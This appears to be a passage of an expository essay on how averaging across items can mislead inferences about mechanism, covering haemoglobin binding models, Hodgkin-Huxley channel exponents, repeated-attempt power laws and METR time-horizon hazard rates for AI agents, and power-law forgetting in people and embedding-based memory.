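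More precise measurements at the two ends of the curve would help to tell the models apart, since Roughton found that curves with the same shape in the middle could differ considerably there. But a KNF model can also have different interactions between different neighbours, which gives it more freedom to fit the measurements. Weaker binding of later oxygens would have contradicted MWC, because in that model binding oxygen can only shift molecules towards the shape that binds it more tightly. In haemoglobin, later oxygens bind more strongly, which both models allow.

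The stronger evidence came from the molecule's structure and from experiments that controlled its shape. X-ray crystallography showed that the subunits are arranged differently with and without oxygen, and *Using the MWC model to describe heterotropic interactions in hemoglobin* identifies these arrangements with R and T. The chemist Quentin Gibson used flashes of light to knock carbon monoxide, which binds to the same sites as oxygen, off haemoglobin. For a moment, the emptied molecules bound it again unusually fast. *Impact of Conformational Substates and Energy Landscapes on Understanding Hemoglobin Kinetics* recounts how John Hopfield, Seiji Ogawa and Robert Shulman later identified this fast form as R that had not yet relaxed to T. The fast binding is hard to reconcile with a model in which affinity depends only on how many sites are full.

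*From protein structure to function via single crystal optical spectroscopy* describes a more direct test. Andrea Mozzarelli and colleagues measured oxygen binding in crystals whose packing held the molecules in the T shape. MWC predicts that such molecules will follow the simple hyperbola, with n = 1, and they did. The prediction was risky because the same protein in solution gives a value near 3. The test supports the model's central idea but not every detail. Some researchers have extended MWC to account for other results, and a few have rejected it. In *A retrospective on statistical mechanical models for hemoglobin allostery*, Eaton (2022) still sees many challenges.

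### Fitting the nerve membrane

A nerve impulse is a brief reversal of the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied it in a squid's giant nerve fibre, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. They used a voltage clamp, a feedback circuit that holds the voltage at a chosen value while the experimenter records the current. By changing the amount of sodium outside the fibre, they separated the sodium current from the potassium current and calculated the membrane's conductance to each ion, which measures how easily that ion crosses.

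When they stepped the voltage up, the potassium conductance rose after a delay. When they stepped it back, the conductance started falling at once. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, described both changes with a variable n, unrelated to Hill's, that has no delay of its own:

g_K = G_K·n⁴

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

G_K is the maximum conductance, and the rates α and β depend only on the voltage. The delay comes from the fourth power. If n starts at 0 and approaches 1, it reaches 0.095 after a tenth of its time constant, but n⁴ reaches only 0.00008. If n instead starts at 1 and falls towards 0, n⁴ drops by a third in the same time.

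They also gave the equation a physical interpretation, in which potassium can cross only where four charged particles are all in position. If each particle is independently in position with probability n, all four are in position with probability n⁴. The path opens after a delay because all four particles must move into position, but it closes promptly because the loss of any one blocks it.

The sodium conductance behaves differently, rising and then falling again even while the voltage stays up. The fall is known as inactivation. For this they used

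g_Na = G_Na·m³h

Here m is the probability that an activating particle is in place, and h is the probability that a separate blocking particle is not in place. After a step up in voltage, m rises quickly and h falls more slowly. Each follows an equation like the one for n, with its own rates, so inactivation proceeds independently of activation.

To fit the potassium equation, Hodgkin and Huxley chose the time constant that best matched the rise in conductance at each voltage. For a step of 26 millivolts it was 3.8 milliseconds. The conductance settled at 6.84 units out of an assumed maximum of 24.31, a fraction of 0.281, so n settled at the fourth root of that fraction, 0.728. Dividing 0.728 by 3.8 gives the rate α = 0.192 per millisecond, and dividing 1 − 0.728 = 0.272 by 3.8 gives the rate β = 0.072 per millisecond. They repeated this for steps from 6 to 109 millivolts, pooled the rates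 from several fibres and drew smooth functions through them. The six functions for n, m and h contain fourteen numerical constants.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the form of their equations partly for convenience. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay in the potassium current better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication. They could also have described the sodium conductance with one variable obeying a more complicated equation, but they chose two separate variables because these were simpler to apply to their results.

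### Predictions without refitting, and a warning

With fourteen constants in the rates alone, a good fit to the clamp data would not be very persuasive by Roberts and Pashler's standards. The test came when Hodgkin and Huxley released the imaginary clamp and calculated what the voltage would do. The total current is

I = C·dV/dt + G_K·n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na·m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which the potassium, sodium and leak currents reverse, and the last term is the small leak current. Hodgkin and Huxley solved the equations numerically and changed none of the constants to fit the new results.

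| Quantity | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the impulse | 18.8 m/s | 21.2 m/s |
| Threshold for an impulse | about 6 mV | about 8 mV |
| Peak conductance (thousandths of a mho per cm²) | 31 to 53 | about 40 |

To find the speed, Hodgkin and Huxley guessed a value and followed the solution through time. If the guess was wrong, the voltage went to plus or minus infinity, so they adjusted the guess until the voltage returned to rest. They did not use the measured speed in this calculation. The equations also reproduced the shape of the impulse, the short period afterwards when the nerve does not respond to a second shock, and the impulse that follows when an inward current is switched off. But the calculated peak was too sharp, partly because the fourth power gave too little delay, and the equations overestimated the potassium exchange across the membrane.

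Although few fitted equations have passed a test this severe, Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the "success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. They had no doubt that equations of a very different form could have described the clamp data equally well, and thought these would probably have predicted the impulse too. They did consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability, controlled by voltage, were enough to explain the behaviour. In Craver's terms, the four particles were still a sketch of how the membrane might work.

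Huxley had good reason to be careful. In *From overshoot to voltage clamp*, Huxley (2002) recalls an earlier calculation that he and Hodgkin made after their first voltage-clamp experiments, which assumed that fat-soluble molecules carried the ions across the membrane. They adjusted the constants to match the measured currents and left out sodium inactivation. The calculated impulse closely resembled a real one, but the mechanism was wrong. Moving carriers should have produced an outward current before the inward sodium current, and later clamp recordings showed no sign of one.

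### What the channels turned out to be

Ions cross the membrane through channels, which are proteins with a pore that opens and closes. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels. In 1991 Roderick MacKinnon counted the subunits of a potassium channel by making cells produce a mixture of normal subunits and mutant ones that resisted a scorpion toxin. The way the toxin's effect varied with the mixture implied four subunits per channel. Each subunit has its own voltage sensor, so the four closely resemble the four particles of 1952.

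The fitted exponent is only a partial guide to the number of subunits in the channel. *Enhancing the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (2015) reports that n⁶ best fitted squid recordings by Kenneth Cole and John Moore. Cole and Moore also found that the potassium current started later if they first pushed the voltage well below its resting level, and they needed a power of about 25 to describe the longest delays. The channel has only four subunits, but each subunit's voltage sensor passes through more than one step, and the channel then opens in a further step that involves all four together.

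Even a perfect fit to n⁴ could not have shown that there were four particles. A single molecule that passes through four steps in order, with forward rates 4α, 3α, 2α and α and backward rates β, 2β, 3β and 4β, would give the same curve. Its steps correspond exactly to having one, two, three or four independent particles in place, so at every moment it is as likely to be open as if it had four such particles. As with Sternberg's serial and parallel searches, more measurements of the curve could not distinguish the two mechanisms.

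The sodium exponent shows how uncertain such a count can be. Hodgkin and Huxley noticed that sodium conductance rises very steeply with voltage, and that six particles with one charge each would explain the steepness, but their equation for the time course has three particles. The two counts are consistent if each of the three carries two charges, though the data did not require that.

The equation was easy to use because it treated m and h as independent, but this assumption matched the channel less well. A sodium channel is one long protein with four similar regions, and its inactivation depends on activation. In 1977 Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla concluded that the part that blocks the pore has little voltage sensitivity of its own and mostly acts after the channel has started to activate. Inactivation therefore begins after a short lag, whereas h starts falling as soon as the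 voltage changes. Later work found that the voltage sensors in three of the regions mainly control opening, while the sensor in the fourth is closely tied to inactivation. The three-and-one pattern in m³h therefore has some basis in the protein.

### What researchers could have known at the time

Any molecule that produces n = 2.5 at equilibrium needs at least three binding sites, so Hill's exponent supported a limited conclusion about haemoglobin's structure. Hill went further and wrongly treated the number as an average clump size. The potassium exponent came closer to the true number of subunits, but there was less reason to trust it. The delay was good evidence that several changes occur before the channel opens, but the number four depended on assuming that those changes were identical and independent, and on stopping at a convenient power.

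Better evidence about haemoglobin was available in Hill's day. According to Edsall, E. Waymouth Reid used osmotic measurements in 1905 to obtain a molecular weight of about 48,000, enough for roughly three iron atoms. Other researchers largely disregarded the result. Two years later, Hüfner and a colleague reported about 16,700, which suited chemists who found it hard to believe in larger molecules. Both sets of measurements had flaws, so a cautious reader in 1910 could have known that the number of iron atoms per molecule was unsettled, but not that it was four.

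In 1952 nobody could have counted the potassium channel's subunits, since even the thickness and composition of the membrane were unknown. But Hodgkin and Huxley saw a way to test their general picture. If charged particles move within the membrane, their movement should produce a small current of its own. They found no sign of this current and concluded that it could hardly exceed a few per cent of the sodium current. Armstrong and Bezanilla recorded it in 1973, confirming that charged parts of the membrane move when the voltage changes. MacKinnon counted the subunits in 1991.

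## AI success rates averaged over many tasks

An oxygen-binding curve is an average over an enormous number of haemoglobin molecules. Researchers who test AI systems usually report averages too, taken over the tasks in a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). If the tasks differ in difficulty, the average can follow an equation that no single task follows. Psychologists who studied practice encountered this problem decades ago, and it has come up again in a debate about why AI agents (language models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) fail at long tasks.

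### Repeated attempts

Suppose a language model has probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which is exponential in k because each extra attempt multiplies it by the same factor. If p is 0.1, the chance that the model has not solved the problem is 35% after 10 attempts, 12% after 20 and 1.5% after 40.

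Now suppose a benchmark contains many problems, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

This is a power law in k + 1, with an exponent of 1.

| Attempts | One problem, p = 0.5 | One problem, p = 0.1 | Average over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 39% | 10% |
| 99 | almost 0 | 0.003% | 1% |

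The average falls more and more slowly because the easier problems tend to be solved first. Among the problems still unsolved after k attempts, the average chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(k + 2). This is 50% on the first attempt, 10% after eight failures and 1% after 98. Each problem's p stays the same throughout, but someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the model's later attempts were worse than its earlier ones.

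The chance p of solving a problem in one attempt may not be spread evenly across problems. If p were at least 0.1 for every problem, the average failure rate after k attempts would fall at least as fast as the exponential 0.9^k. If p were exactly zero for 5% of the problems, the failure rate would level off at 5%. The shape of the curve after many attempts therefore depends on how many problems have a p close to zero.

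Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the failure rate approaches A·k^(−b) if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). They also proved that, under mild conditions, the failure rate follows this power law only if the density has that form. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it, so the failure rate is roughly proportional to the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the density is proportional to p^(b−1), that share is proportional to (1/k)^b. An even spread has constant density, which gives b = 1, as in the table.

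They tested this on existing data in which language models from the Pythia family made 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the calculation requires. The averages across problems followed power laws. (Strictly, they fitted the power law to the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate when failures are rare.) The exponent b rose from 0.19 for the smallest model, with 70 million weights, to 0.37 for the largest, with 12 billion. For the largest model, the fitted equation gives an average success rate of 1.6% with one attempt and 87% with 10,000.

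The exponent describes how difficult the problems are for a given model, so it depends on who chose the problems as well as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that follow a neat law. The power law can't continue for ever on a finite benchmark. If a model can solve all 128 problems, the hardest one eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the average then falls exponentially too.

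This case is unusually favourable for inferring something from an average. Because each attempt starts afresh from the same prompt, we know in advance that the curve for a single problem is exponential. The only unknown is how p varies, and we can infer this from the average for the hardest problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that attempts do not start afresh in methods where the model learns from earlier ones, for example by reading the resulting error messages.

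### Better forecasts from the same idea

Knowing where the power law comes from also helps to predict its exponent. The usual method is to measure the average success rate for small numbers of attempts, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated how p varies across problems and calculated the exponent from that. On synthetic data, for which they knew the true exponent, their method's relative error was about a tenth of the usual method's. The usual method would have required between 100 and 10,000 times as much computation to be as accurate. On the real data, with all 10,000 attempts per problem, the two methods gave roughly the same exponent.

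Several of the same researchers later found a flaw in the new method. Many problems have no successes in the sample, so the method sorted the estimated values of p into bins, and the choice of bins made problems look harder than they were. When Kazdan and colleagues simulated problems with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted distribution had too many problems near zero. The researchers replaced the bins with a beta-binomial model, which assumes that p follows a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves, and fits the counts of successes and failures directly. It predicted at least as well as the earlier methods for every model, number of attempts and sampling budget they tried.

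Extending a straight line on a log-log plot beyond the data is risky. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.2. At 10 attempts, the first term is 0.09 and the second is only 0.006, so the data look like a power law with an exponent close to 1. At 10,000 attempts, the first term has shrunk to 0.00009, but the second is still 0.0016. A forecast based on the first term alone would fit the first ten attempts well but be too low by a factor of almost 20 at 10,000.

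### The law of practice

Psychologists had a similar problem with practice, which makes people faster at almost any task, though each further round of practice helps less. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on tasks from motor skills to problem solving. After averaging over the participants, they found that a power law fitted better than an exponential in all 15 (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018, *Refining the Law of Practice*). This became known as the power law of practice, and psychologists built theories of learning around it.

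When improvement follows a power law rather than an exponential, each session removes a smaller proportion of the remaining possible improvement than the one before, as if the learner were losing the ability to learn. But averaging can produce this pattern even when each learner's proportion stays constant. Suppose two learners start with the same excess time, meaning time above their eventual best, and one removes half of what remains in each session while the other removes a tenth. Their average excess falls by 30% in the first session. By the tenth, the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, so the average falls by only about 10% a session.

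In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted the curves separately for each participant and condition in 17 data sets. An exponential fitted better than a power law in most cases. *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) later proved mathematically that averaging other curves can produce a power law. Evans and colleagues reanalysed the same 17 data sets and one more, using methods that allow for differences in the equations' flexibility. In a clear majority of the tasks, the best description was an exponential that starts after a period of slower learning.

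Heathcote and his colleagues could settle the question because each participant had practised enough times to have their own learning curve. Researchers who study how AI agents perform on longer tasks have no comparable curve for any single task.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It published its first chart in March 2025 and added new models until May 2026. The later version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. Engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task in total, and METR averages the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI agent then attempts the tasks, often several times each,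 and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises. An equivalent way to write this is

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take people a time t. The time horizon, h, is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β is the slope. If β is 1, doubling the length of the task halves the odds of success, so the success rate is 50% at h, 33% at 2h and 20% at 4h. This is Hill's equation again, with time in place of pressure and failures in place of bound oxygen.

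The curve describes the data reasonably well, but not perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian predicted held-out results better by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, but that outside that range difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

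### A constant chance of failure

METR's equation doesn't explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation. He asked why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour one, which might seem to be just one eight-hour task after another. His answer used the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. If this is constant for every minute of work, measured by how long a person would take, then

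S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The time horizon is then a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

A chain of subtasks would produce this curve. If a one-hour task consists of six ten-minute subtasks, each with an independent 89% chance of success, and a single failure ruins the task, the agent completes about half of such tasks. Ord presented the good fit as indirect evidence for this mechanism, which he said would imply that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

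The exponential fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one free parameter instead of two. Its constant hazard also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at that point, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the results were.

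A similar fit from mathematics suggests that a good exponential fit isn't strong evidence for a chain of subtasks. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems. They grouped the problems by how long the fastest human solvers had taken and fitted an exponential to the success rates. The median R² was 0.92 for the 22 systems with the most data. But they point out that these problems often reward a single correct insight rather than a long series of steps without an error. That makes a chain of subtasks a doubtful explanation for the fit.

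### A hazard that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) doubted that the hazard would be constant, since hazards rarely are in medicine. People are more likely to die in infancy and old age than in between. He refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The extra parameter, κ, is the shape parameter. As a task goes on, the hazard falls if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1 (Ord's exponential), and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI system, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton suggested that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while AI systems keep making errors throughout.

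He was careful about how much weight the estimates could bear. The two parameters are correlated, there is little data for the weaker systems, and METR's longer tasks are usually harder as well as longer. The Weibull curve also fitted no better overall than METR's. It was the better of the two for seven language models, and METR's was better for the other seven. The curves nearly coincide at moderate success rates but differ at the extremes, as this example of an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour shows:

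| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 20% | 2.3 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.7 hours |

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted Hamilton's conclusion and wrote that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He noted that the Weibull curve was bound to fit at least as well as the exponential, since it includes the exponential as a special case, but he was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every AI system. He remained unsure how to choose between the Weibull curve and METR's, though he slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data. The data don't show which is right, even though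 the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is about twenty times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's.

He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low κ, like the human value, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was unremarkable. He was puzzled to find that the estimate was similar to those for other AI systems, and suspected that there was too little data on any one system to explain the discrepancy.

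The argument from κ has the same weakness as the argument from the power law of practice. It depends on treating a curve averaged over different tasks as the history of a single task. Ord had mentioned this danger himself in 2025, when he noticed that people's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. He wrote that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but that the same curve would appear if each person had a constant hazard and some were more able than others.

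### The same curve from three kinds of hazard

METR's curve with a slope of exactly 1 shows how this can happen. Suppose every task has a constant hazard λ, so that the chance of completing it is e^(−λt). Suppose too that λ varies from task to task, with density h·e^(−hλ), so that low hazards are more common than high ones. The average success rate is

∫₀^∞ h·e^(−hλ)·e^(−λt) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

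This is the continuous version of the calculation for repeated attempts. The average hazard falls from 1/h on the shortest tasks to 1/(2h) at t = h, even though the hazard within each task is constant.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed how far the problem extends. Zhao's main model gives each task its own difficulty Z and lets the hazard change in the same way within every task. The chance of completing a task of length t is

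p = e^(−Z·(t/s)^c)

where s sets the unit of time. The shape c has the same meaning as Hamilton's κ, but it applies within a task, while κ describes the average over tasks. Take METR's curve with a slope of 0.8, S = 1/(1 + (t/h)^0.8). Zhao proved that c could be 0.8, 1, 2 or anything else from 0.8 upwards, and that a suitable spread of difficulties would give this same curve every time. A hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task can therefore produce identical success rates at every task length. No number of additional tasks could separate these possibilities if the agent attempted each one only once.

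The larger c is, the more the tasks must differ in difficulty. With a rising hazard, the success rate on equally difficult tasks would drop steeply with length, so only a wide mix of easy and hard tasks can give an average that declines as gently as METR's.

The same reasoning applies to Hamilton's estimates. A Weibull fit with κ = 0.6 implies only that c is at least 0.6, which allows a constant or rising hazard. Zhao simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, and a Weibull fit to the results still gave an estimated κ of 0.53.

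A slope β above 1 would be more informative because it would imply that the hazard within tasks rises over at least part of their length, provided the spread of difficulties is the same for short and long tasks. When β is above 1, the hazard calculated from METR's curve rises at first. A mixture of tasks with constant or falling hazards can't produce this rise, because the hard tasks fail early and leave the easier ones, which lowers the average hazard.

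The slope also determines the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, which is exactly a quarter when β is 1 and larger when β is above 1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons are 15 and 59 minutes, so its slope is almost exactly at the boundary value of 1. Zhao analysed 32 AI systems in METR's first data release, and the estimated slope was above 1 for 15 of them, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the second release, it was above 1 for only one of 20. Zhao gives no margins of error for these slopes, and several are close to 1, so the slopes are weak evidence.

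### What repeated runs add

Running an agent twice on each task shows how much its chance of success varies between tasks. At t = h, the average success rate is 50%. Both runs would succeed 25% of the time if the agent had an even chance on every task, but 50% of the time if it always completed half of the tasks and never completed the others.

The three hazards give results between these extremes. If the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is p² = e^(−2Z·(t/s)^c). Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/c) times as long. So the curve for two successes is METR's curve again, with every length multiplied by that factor. For β = 0.8, this gives:

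| Hazard within a task | Shape c | Chance that both runs succeed at t = h | Two runs of a one-hour task are as hard as one run of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 0.33 | 2.4 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 0.36 | 2 hours |
| Rises | 2 | 0.43 | 1.4 hours |

The differences are small but measurable. With two runs on each of about 900 tasks of length h, the gap between 0.33 and 0.36 would be roughly twice the standard error. For the gap between 0.36 and 0.43, about 220 tasks would be enough.

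METR's data contain many repeated runs, and their results agree more often than they would if tasks of the same length were equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that an AI system's runs on a task would then all have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which four runs in a row succeed half the time. On average, this length was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times shorter, so the result suggests that the hazard rises.

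Zhao then estimated 1/c for each AI system in METR's two data releases, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and partly overlap. The hazard falls within tasks if 1/c is above 1 and rises if it is below 1. In the main analyses, no system's 95% interval lay entirely above 1. The data therefore give no sign of the falling hazard that Hamilton and Ord inferred, though they don't rule it out for most systems.

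The strongest systems, those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes, show some evidence of a rising hazard. The most careful comparison used only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together might share a technical fault. In the first release, the intervals for all five of these systems lay below 1. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), which corresponds to a c of about 3. In the second release, only five of the ten systems in this group had enough runs for the comparison, and three of those five intervals lay below 1.

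### What the reanalysis assumes

Results from the second release also depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The intervals for nine of the ten strongest systems lay below 1 when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed completing. The cause is unclear. The expert estimates may contain errors, or the two groups of tasks may differ in some other way.

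Zhao lists several further assumptions that the data can't confirm. One is that nothing apart from the difficulty of the task makes two runs more likely to have the same outcome. If something did, such as a shared fault, the tasks would appear to differ more than they do and the hazard would appear to rise. Zhao looked for extra agreement within batches and found no clear sign of it, but the test would usually have missed a small effect. Comparing different batches doesn't help if the same fault affects all of them.

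The estimate of 1/c also depends on which tasks METR chose to run repeatedly. If it had rerun the harder long tasks more often, the spread of difficulties would no longer be the same at every length. In two of Zhao's artificial examples, this kind of selection raised the estimate from the true value of 1 to 1.14 and 1.73. Random errors in the human times would also raise it. Both problems would hide a rising hazard rather than make one appear.

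Zhao proved that if the hazard within tasks never rises, the two-run curve must be equivalent to tasks at least twice as long, whether or not the hazard has the Weibull form. But the estimates rely on METR's equation for the average success rate. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found suggests that this equation is only approximate. Zhao tried a version without the equation, but the intervals became too wide to be useful.

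Even if all these assumptions hold, a c above 1 need not mean that an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works. That conclusion assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data can't show whether this is true, because each task has only one length. Tasks that take people twice as long may instead be more than twice as hard for an AI system from the start, which would produce the same estimates without errors compounding.

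Zhao proposes an experiment that could separate these explanations. Researchers would run an agent many times on each of several nested portions of a long task, such as its first half-hour, first hour and first two hours. This would give them a curve for a single task, as Heathcote and his colleagues had for each learner. They could also insert an error partway through and see whether the agent recovers, which would test Ord's original suggestion that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely correct their mistakes.

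## Power-law forgetting in people and language models

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published measurements of his own forgetting. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and recorded how much time he saved when relearning them. He forgot quickly at first, then much more slowly. A power law has this shape, and researchers have since fitted power laws to forgetting in other people, in databases searched by meaning and in language models. Some of them infer from the similar curves that people and machines forget for the same reason.

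### Forgetting curves in people

John Wixted and Ebbe Ebbesen compared six equations in *On the Form of Forgetting* (1991). In two experiments, people recalled words or recognised faces. In a third, pigeons saw a stimulus and had to pick the matching one after a delay. A power law fit all three sets of results better than linear, exponential, exponential-power, hyperbolic and logarithmic curves. It also fit Ebbinghaus's data.

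If single memories follow a power law, they become more durable with age, because the proportion lost each day keeps shrinking. But in 1997 Richard Anderson and Ryan Tweney argued that averaging could produce the power law. In one example, a memory falls from 95 to 90 to 86 at three successive times, and another falls from 75 to 4 to 0.2. Both are exponentials, but a power law fits their averages of 85, 47 and 43 better than an exponential does (R² of 0.93 against 0.84). Geometric averaging, which multiplies the values and takes a root, avoids this problem because the geometric average of exponentials is always an exponential. When Anderson and Tweney reanalysed a short-term memory experiment from 1962, a power law fitted the ordinary averages better, but an exponential fitted the geometric averages better.

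Their simulations suggested that this distortion needs large differences between the curves. With 20 simulated people whose forgetting rates varied at random, the power law fit better than the exponential in only 5% of experiments. Random errors in the scores had a larger effect. Scores can't fall below zero, so errors push the average up when little memory is left, which flattens the end of the curve. With large enough errors, the power law fit better in 97% of experiments, even though every simulated person's memory decayed exponentially.

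Wixted and Ebbesen replied the same year. Their conclusions held when they used geometric averages, and a power law also described individual people's curves much better than an exponential did. Later work on individuals was less clear. In one analysis, an exponential fitted each person's data best, but a power law did better in a Bayesian comparison that accounted for the equations' flexibility.

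Even one person's curve is an average over many words or faces, so the argument in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* can apply within a person too. The share of items recalled also depends on how strong a memory must be for recall. Suppose the strengths of someone's memories have a bell-shaped distribution, their average is three standard deviations above the level needed for recall, and every memory loses one standard deviation of strength a day. The person recalls 98% of the items after one day, 84% after two, 50% after three and 16% after four. The recall curve is S-shaped, although each memory loses strength at a constant rate.

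One way to avoid this problem is to estimate memory strength itself, a latent variable. *A Power-Law Model of Psychological Memory Strength in Short- and Long-Term Recognition* reports a recognition experiment in which strengths estimated with a formal model closely followed a power law of the lag between study and test. The model also accounted for individual people's response times. This is better evidence than a curve of percentages, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how strength affects responses.

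### Decay and interference

None of these curves shows why people forget. In decay theories, memories fade with time, while in interference theories, other memories block them. Suppose each new memory has a small chance μ of blocking an old one, and new memories arrive at a steady rate λ. The chance that the old memory is still accessible after time t is then e^(−μλt). A memory that decayed at the rate μλ would give the same curve, so an experimenter has to vary the amount of new learning while keeping the delay the same to tell the two explanations apart.

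Psychologists have long studied forgetting by teaching people to pair a word A with B, then A with C, and then testing their memory for B. *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting* (Wixted, 2004) describes traditional theories as committed to the idea that such experiments capture the most important elements of forgetting. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later learning speeds up forgetting and that the effect depends on how similar the new material is to the old. Passive decay predicts neither result, although some decay could still occur alongside interference from new material.

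### Adding competitors to a store of facts

Barman and colleagues tested the two explanations in an artificial memory, where they could control both. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. They stored 1,000 facts with ages spread over 30 simulated days. To answer a query q, the system gave each stored memory m the score

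cos(q, m)·(1 + βt)^(−0.5)

and returned the memory with the highest score. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, t is the memory's age in days, and β sets the speed of decay. They then fitted a power law to the success rate at different ages. They report an exponent of about 0.009 with no competitors and 0.46 with 10,000 unrelated sentences added, close to the value of about 0.5 that they give for people. They concluded that competition produces forgetting in this system and time alone does not.

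The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. Without competitors, the right memory usually comes first however far its score has fallen, so the exponent was bound to be small. But if age played no part in the system, competitors would make old and new facts equally hard to find, and the curve would be flat. With β at 0.5, the lowest value Barman and colleagues tried when searching for good settings, a 30-day-old memory keeps only a quarter of its score. Even if that memory matched the query perfectly, a recent competitor with a cosine of 0.3 would beat it. Forgetting over time therefore needs both competitors and something that depends on age, which they built in. The experiment lacks a control that keeps the competitors and removes every effect of age.

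The fifty-fold contrast also seems to combine two experiments. In the detailed results, the 0.009 exponent comes from a separate test with 200 target sentences and vectors reduced to 64 dimensions. In that test, 10,000 competitors from the same articles as the targets raised the exponent to 0.105, and 40,000 raised it to 0.161. Competition clearly affected the exponent, but the like-for-like increase with 10,000 competitors was about twelvefold, and the exponent stayed far below the human one.

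The match with people is weak evidence for another reason. Barman and colleagues chose the noise and decay settings after a search, and they acknowledge that the exponent "sits within a tuned region of parameter space". It also ranged from 0.34 to 0.82 between runs, and the average R² was 0.76. Results for a smaller embedding model, MiniLM, show that the exponent can even be a misleading measure of how much a system forgets:

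| Competitors from the same articles | Facts retrieved | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.678 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1.069 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.000 |

An exponent of zero means that recall success does not change with the age of the item, which is true of both a perfect memory and one that always fails.

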